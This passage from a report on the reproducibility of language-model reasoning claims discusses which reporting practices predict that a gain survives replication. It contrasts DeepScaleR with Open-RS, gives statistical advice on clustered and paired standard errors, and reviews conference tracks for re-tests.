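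The reasoning claims have a median of 0.29 and a plausible range of about 0.3 to 0.5, so they are similar to psychology's or somewhat worse. The comparison is loose, because the psychology figures are correlations and the reasoning figures are differences in accuracy. The psychologists also tried to repeat each study closely, whereas many of the re-tests here changed the model, the questions or the baseline.

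The causes of the shrinkage may differ too. Publishing mainly the significant results of small studies can inflate even honestly measured effects so much that they shrink by half or more on replication, and the same can happen with language models tested on small benchmarks. But in the training papers, baseline errors caused much of the shrinkage. A psychologist who repeats an experiment normally collects new control and treatment groups, so a badly measured control does not carry over. Three of the four papers behind the six trained models used the same older scores as their control.

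## Reporting practices that go with survival

Papers that share their code and state their settings reproduce more often than papers that don't. The evidence comes from a few studies, most of them small, that measured whether other people could reproduce a paper's results. That is a weaker test than whether a gain survives against a good baseline. No one seems to have measured a link between survival and the practices that address baselines, noise and leaked questions. The argument for these practices is that each would have caught an error in a paper on reasoning, or made it easier to find.

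### Features of papers that reproduce

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). A paper generally counted as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper, ten of which were significantly related to success. The table gives success rates for five of the 26.

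| Feature | Reproduced, with the feature | Reproduced, without it |
|---|---|---|
| An author answered Raff's questions | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |
| The paper specifies its hyperparameters (training settings) | 138 of 192 (72%) | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| The authors released code | 92 of 136 (68%) | 70 of 119 (59%) |
| Some of the data is public | 138 of 213 (65%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| The experiments need a computer cluster | 0 of 10 (0%) | 162 of 245 (66%) |

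The differences for code and data are not significant. Raff never used the code that authors had released, so the result for code suggests only that papers with code are not much better written than papers without it. It doesn't show how much the code helps someone who runs it.

The effect of author replies is probably exaggerated. Raff wrote to authors about only 50 papers and reproduced 46% of those, compared with 68% of the rest, so these papers were probably already proving hard to reproduce. Raff also notes that a reply may have encouraged further attempts.

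All the results depend on one person's skills and interests, and the papers predate today's language models. Replication failed for all ten papers that needed a cluster, which is a bad sign for claims about training large models, though ten papers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Released code seems to matter more when people use it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). If sharing code made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 6% of the time. The standard for success was lenient, as one paper counts as reproduced even though the team completed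 only one of its ten experiments.

Gundersen and colleagues also found that poor documentation of the data did more harm than poor documentation of the code. They failed to reproduce any of the five papers whose description of a dataset did not match the version online. Their evidence on code documentation is weaker, because only papers that shared code could have poorly documented code, and they reproduced nearly all of those papers anyway.

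Sharing has become much more common. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among papers with experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Another 27% of the 2024 papers had open data only, so Coakley and colleagues estimated the share of reproducible papers from the two rates above:

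0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% = 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. Nobody tried to reproduce the papers for this estimate. Its most important input, the 86% rate, comes from seven papers and has a 95% interval of about 49% to 97%.

In RECLAIM, the 2026 test of AI agents on 100 conference papers, Salunkhe and colleagues grouped the papers by what their authors had released and reported the best agent's result for each group.

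| Released materials | Papers the best agent reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 14 of 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 9 of 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 5 of 33 | 15% |

The first two results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the third from Muse Spark 1.2. On papers without code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced only four of 33 (12%). That drop from 41% is significant, but its drop from 41% to 27% on papers without weights is not, and the other three agents did about as well without weights as with them. Code therefore seems to matter more than weights.

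The authors chose what to release, so the groups may differ in other ways, such as how complicated the methods are. The agents may also have seen some of the released code during training.

### Practices that would have caught known errors

Releasing code, data and models does not ensure that a gain survives replication. Dang and Ngo released all of these for Open-RS, and none of its three gains survived. Someone who runs released code will usually reproduce any faulty baseline too. The next table pairs seven practices, including more specific forms of openness, with problems from the re-tests.

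| Practice | Problem it would have caught or helped resolve |
|---|---|
| Check the baseline against official or independent scores | The random-reward paper put the untrained model at 49.4% on MATH-500; the standardized re-test found 64.3% |
| Give the baseline equal tuning and compute | Debate's 4-point lead over voting came from comparing nine answers with three |
| Average many attempts and report the uncertainty | Open-RS3's 17.9-point gain on AIME'24 shrank to 1.0 |
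| Test several model families | Random rewards raised a Qwen model's score but did little for Llama and OLMo |
| Use questions newer than the model | LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME'24 and lost 0.9 on AIME'25 |
| Report every variant | EmotionPrompt's headline gain came from the best of eleven phrases |
| Release trained models and individual answers | Nobody outside the team could re-test the random-reward models under a better prompt |

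Checking the baseline would probably have helped most. Of the 18 claims with a retained gain, nine had a baseline that was too low: DeepScaleR, FastCuRL, the three Open-RS models, the two GRPO results on MATH500, SRFT and LUFFY. To check an untrained public model, a team may only need to look up a published score. A baseline that the team trains itself, such as the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model in the LUFFY paper, has no official score, but the team can train it again with a second program, as Limozin and colleagues did to confirm their bug fixes.

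Readers can easily check whether methods used equal compute if a paper reports the calls and tokens for each. They will find it harder to judge whether the methods were tuned equally, because that depends on how many settings the team tried for each one. For example, a reader would have to compare several papers to notice that SRFT's SFT baseline used a low learning rate.

Testing several model families shows how widely a result holds. The random-reward team did this and found that the effect was largely confined to Qwen models. But failure on another model does not refute the original result, as the mixed results for Tree of Thoughts showed.

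New questions reduce the risk of leaked answers, but there are usually few of them, which makes scores noisier. A team that switches from MATH500 to AIME'25, for example, goes from 500 questions to 30.

Reporting every variant can help others check a gain even when the headline claim is misleading. EmotionPrompt's developers published the average result as well as the best one, so Vaugrante and colleagues could recalculate the gain. Similarly, Wu could reanalyse the effect of adding "Wait" because the s1 team had published its model's individual answers.

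### Why DeepScaleR held up and Open-RS did not

The number of attempts per question seems to be a poor predictor of whether a gain survives replication. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 attempts per question on AIME'24 for the Open-RS models and 16 for DeepScaleR, but of the two, only DeepScaleR's gain survived.

However, the published Open-RS scores don't fit an average over 32 attempts. All six scores on AIME'24 and AMC'23 correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. An average over 32 attempts would do so only about one time in 32, so the chance of all six doing so is about one in a billion. Dang and Ngo also define their measure as the share of problems solved on the first attempt. The evaluation command in knoveleng's *Open RS* (2025), the project's code page, sets the temperature to 0.6, so a second run would probably have given different scores.

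DeepScaleR's 43.1% on AIME'24 cannot come from a single attempt at each of the 30 questions, because the closest possible score would be 13 correct, or 43.3%. It fits 207 correct answers out of 480, or 16 attempts per question. The table covers the full list of practices for both projects.

| Practice | DeepScaleR | Open-RS |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agrees with the re-test | On AIME'24, but far too low on AMC'23 and OlympiadBench | Same scores, copied |
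| Baseline and new model tested alike | Apparently, on AIME'24 | No |
| Attempts per question on AIME'24 | 16 | Probably 1 |
| Margins of error in the table of scores | No | No |
| Starting models | 1 | 1 |
| Results on AIME'25 | No | No |
| Variants reported | Training logs | Three models and their training curves |
| Released materials | Model, code, data and evaluation logs | Models, code and data |

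The two projects differ mainly in the number of attempts and in how they measured the baseline, but also in how much training they did. Dang and Ngo estimate that DeepScaleR's training cost $3,629, compared with $42 for their own. DeepScaleR's gain may have survived because more training made it larger, rather than because of how it was reported.

DeepScaleR's AIME'24 score also fell in the re-test, by 6.1 points, even though it was based on sixteen attempts. The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, counting only the randomness of the answers. The release of an unusually high-scoring version or a difference between the tests could explain it. Luo and colleagues published their evaluation logs, so outsiders can examine the original answers.

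Other models give mixed evidence. Five of the teams that further trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B appear in both the list of attempts and the survival count. The gains of DeepScaleR and FastCuRL (16 attempts each) and II-Thought (64) survived, while those of STILL-3 (5) and Open-RS (probably 1) did not. If attempts were unrelated to survival, the three teams with the most attempts would be the three survivors one time in ten. Oat-Zero and LIMR are counterexamples, since their gains survived although Oat-Zero was evaluated with only one attempt on AIME'24 and LIMR with four. Both started from base models, and their gains on larger benchmarks were large enough to distinguish from noise.

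### Statistical advice for small and large tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise teams to report the mean and standard deviation over at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. Of the 20 models they list with a stated number of answers, 12 met that standard on AIME'24, or nine if Open-RS used only one attempt. Two of those nine are s1.1 models with 64 answers at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be nearly identical. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), which examines how test design can inflate reasoning claims, uses 64 attempts and leaves the seed unset so that each attempt gets new random choices.

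More attempts do not replace more questions. Clustered standard errors account for this by treating all the answers to one question as a group:

standard error = √(B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k))

where n is the number of questions, k the number of attempts at each, B the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between attempts at the same question. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24, B ÷ n is about 28.5 and W ÷ n about 39.7, in squared percentage points. With ten attempts, the standard error is √(28.5 + 3.97), or 5.7 points. Treating the 300 answers as independent would give 2.6 points, less than half as much.

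A paired test can make the standard error of a gain much smaller. Suppose a baseline answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, and a new method fixes 30 wrong answers but spoils 15 right ones. The gain is 15 questions, or 3 points. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the gain would not be significant. The paired calculation uses only the 45 questions where the results differ:

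standard error = √(45 − 15² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 = 1.3 points

The gain is now more than two standard errors from zero. When each model attempts a question several times, a team can average the attempts at each question and then compare the averages, which also accounts for clustering. Outsiders can run this test only if the team releases its results for each question.

Teams can also calculate beforehand how many questions they need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain, the number is roughly

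n = (2.8 × s ÷ gain)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models on one question. In the example, s is about 30 points, so detecting a 3-point gain takes about 780 questions and detecting a 1-point gain about 7,000. A team with 500 questions would miss a true 3-point gain about 39% of the time. On AIME'24, Open Reasoner Zero's gain had a standard error of at least 4.2 points, so a gain like that would have to be about 12 points to be detected reliably.

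The usual formula for error bars can fail on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise in a position paper against using that theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. If a model answers 29 of 30 questions correctly, the formula gives a 95% interval of 90% to 103%, although no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, gives 83% to 99%. This problem matters more as models approach perfect scores on exams such as AIME.

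Researchers follow this advice inconsistently. The October version of the standardized re-test added paired tests, but the 2024 replication of prompting methods seems to have used an unpaired test on only 150 questions per benchmark. Many original papers report no measure of uncertainty.

### Conference tracks for re-tests

Re-tests take time and bring little recognition, because conferences mostly reward new methods. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. It mentions a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten only a badly tuned baseline. They reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, because they believed other researchers would not value one. Chandak and colleagues' reanalysis of reinforcement-learning baselines also appeared informally, as a blog post.

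Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name of their proposed conference track because a result can reproduce and still support the wrong conclusion, as happened with random rewards. They want conferences to link each critique to the original paper and give its authors a chance to respond. They also discuss the objections that main conference tracks already accept some critiques, that a special track could attract hostile or trivial submissions, and that a refutation can be wrong. In one case, researchers reported that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

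The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is an official track at NeurIPS 2026. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers write that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and they appear in its proceedings, not in those of NeurIPS.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to claims published in leading conferences and journals since 2025. This excludes the prompting papers of 2022 and 2023 and claims published only on web pages or as preprints. The organisers strongly recommend that authors share their code but do not require it.

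Reporting requirements may also have less effect than they seem to. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, but Coakley and colleagues found that the share of its papers with open code grew by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after. The share that described their hardware grew much faster afterwards, by 11.7 points a year compared with 0.8 before. These figures don't show whether the checklist made the reported gains more reliable.
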